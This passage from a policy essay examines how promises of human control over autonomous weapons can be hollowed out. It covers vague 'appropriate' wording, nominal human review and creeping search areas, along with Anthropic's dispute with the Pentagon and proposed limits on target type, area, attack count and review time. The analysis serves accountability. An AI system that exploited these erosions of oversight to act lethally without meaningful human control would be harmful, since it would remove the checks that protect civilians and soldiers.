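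The ban on targeting people could also lead to more soldiers' deaths. If a dozen soldiers hold a trench and the enemy jams their radios, a gun that can fire on attackers by itself may save the soldiers' lives. The ICRC replies that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The attackers might be wounded or trying to surrender, and the software would have to detect this. The ICRC also expects police forces to acquire such weapons and armed groups to misuse them. Human Rights Watch also raises concerns about algorithmic bias and human dignity in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026).

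These are good reasons, but under a ban the soldiers in the trench would still have to keep someone operating the gun, perhaps by cable from a shelter. Being able to control it from a shelter makes the ban much easier to defend than it would be if the only alternative were a soldier in the open. The ICRC renewed its call on 3 December 2026 in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), less than two weeks after the review conference.

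A ban on targeting people would not protect people inside vehicles and aircraft, such as the jet crews killed in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

### Keeping a promise in words

A government can keep a promise of human control, without announcing any new policy, while the control itself shrinks. This can happen, for example, if the promise requires only "appropriate" human judgment. Suppose a commander at first approves each howitzer that a drone attacks, later approves attacks anywhere in a particular orchard, and eventually approves attacks across a whole valley for a day. At each stage, the commander can say that human judgment was "appropriate" to the circumstances, especially if radio jamming has made closer supervision impossible.

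Words like "appropriate" have a legitimate use, because how much control an attack needs depends on the context, as Canada argued in September. But no one outside the army can tell when "appropriate" has come to mean too little control.

Several governments also wanted to loosen the measures for exercising control. Israel proposed that the measures could include certain steps "where appropriate", and described them as tools rather than requirements. Bangladesh warned that such phrases turn safeguards into options. The ICRC noted that the measures were already general, since none set a maximum area or length of time.

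Pakistan identified a subtler problem with a duty that requires only care. A commander who studies the mission diligently before launch has fulfilled it, even if nobody can influence the weapon afterwards. The 2023 political declaration asks for care, which concerns how people behave rather than what they are able to do.

The other way is to keep a person in the process who has no real chance to refuse. Bangladesh said control should not become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria asked for language that would exclude nominal human involvement. A target reviewer with 20 seconds per name satisfies a rule that a human must approve every attack, and so does an operator who sees only the software's conclusion and not the video behind it. Bessent's account of the agreement in Shenzhen has the same weakness, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without being able to change it.

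Continued use can then make a reduced human role the accepted one. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that militaries help set standards for the use of force by how they develop and use weapons, regardless of what diplomats are discussing. Bode and Tom Watts applied this to air defence in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), finding that decades of automation had left operators with a small but very difficult role. This role became normal because armies and navies kept using the systems, with hardly any debate about whether it was acceptable.

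Events in Geneva fit this theory. The United States suggested in September that governments exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, and said this would "directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". India also wanted governments to share their best practices. Such exchanges could expose weak safeguards, but only states that have the weapons have much practice to share. If governments wait several years before writing rules, the rules may mostly describe what those states already do.

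The theory explains how low standards spread, but their spread is not inevitable, because practice can also support stricter standards. The ICRC defended its measures partly by saying that armies already use them, and the British Reaper crews who waited for an hour over a farmer helped show what careful control looks like.

### When a supplier sets the limit

Companies can also commit to human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions from a supplier and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians.

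On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

A company that insists on a limit can lose its customer to a supplier that does not. Such a limit is therefore weak protection unless most suppliers adopt it or a law requires it. One can also reasonably object on democratic grounds to letting a company decide how an elected government may defend the country, even when the company's limit is sensible.

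The limit was also narrow. According to InternetUA, the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent about 14 minutes on each, so the number alone does not show that anyone rushed. Even if reviewers did rush, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have applied, because people still approved the strikes.

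### Which limits would hold?

Obeying a useful limit should not get many soldiers killed, and outsiders should be able to notice when an army abandons it. By these standards, a limit on the type of target looks strongest. Engineers can build it into the software, investigators can often check compliance by examining the wreckage or the victims, and it does not depend on a tired operator paying attention. It also allows defence against missiles. It is weakest in trench fighting, where soldiers would most want an exception.

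Limits on area and duration work together. Suppose that, in each square kilometre, the software mistakes something harmless for a howitzer once every 100 hours. The expected number of mistakes is

mistakes = 0.01 × area in km² × hours

Searching an orchard of a quarter of a square kilometre for one hour gives 0.0025 mistakes, or one in every 400 missions. Searching a valley of 100 square kilometres for a day gives 24. Limits on search area and time can therefore prevent many mistakes, but a commander can change both with a few clicks, and nobody outside would know. A commander whose unit is in danger of being overrun will be strongly tempted to set a larger search area.

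A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage if the other estimates turn out to be wrong. Norway and Nigeria wanted the UN text to mention it, and Norway called it a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. After a set number of attacks, a person would have to authorise more. But a limit of one attack per weapon would not constrain the use of drones that destroy themselves on impact, because a commander could launch 20 of them without breaking it. The limit has to apply to the commander's decision, so that one authorisation covers, for example, three attacks by the whole group.

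A minimum review time would directly address hurried approvals, but only some decisions allow time for it. A ship's crew with eight seconds to decide could not spend four minutes on review, whereas forces targeting a suspected militant asleep at home could, because waiting would put them in no more danger. A rule could therefore require a minimum for planned attacks and exempt defence against incoming weapons. Officers might then describe more attacks as urgent, as happened in Uruzgan. Reviewers could also wait out the minimum without looking at the screen, so they would need to record what they had checked.

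Legislative approval would be far too slow for individual attacks. It could work for larger decisions, such as buying a weapon that targets people or removing a limit on the type of target. A minister would then have to defend the change in public, where voters' general dislike of autonomous weapons might have some influence. But a government can avoid such a vote by redefining the terms that require it, as the Obama administration did with "hostilities" over Libya.

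John Williams's *Democracy and Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2015) asked whether attempts at regulation miss the point. Democracies may not be the best guardians of limits on these weapons. They have parliaments, courts and journalists who can expose a broken promise, but their leaders also have the most to gain from sparing soldiers. Among democracies, Austria and Ireland pressed for strong rules in Geneva, while the United States and Israel resisted them. Austria and Ireland have much less reason to expect a war in which they would need the weapons.

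The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 shows what can happen when that expectation changes. It is binding and precisely defines the weapon it bans as one designed to explode when a person comes near or touches it. The ICRC borrowed much of that wording for its proposal. Yet after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty so they could defend their borders with mines again. They faced a similar choice between a humanitarian limit and the safety of their own side, though they were motivated by fear for their countries' survival rather than the casualty aversion of a war of choice.

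Even so, the treaty made the change visible. Each government had to argue its case in parliament and give six months' notice. A state at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, which is one reason Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty instead of leaving it. The treaty's terms were clear enough for other states to dispute whether the suspension was legal. An army that stretched the meaning of "appropriate human judgment" in the same circumstances would not have to tell anyone.
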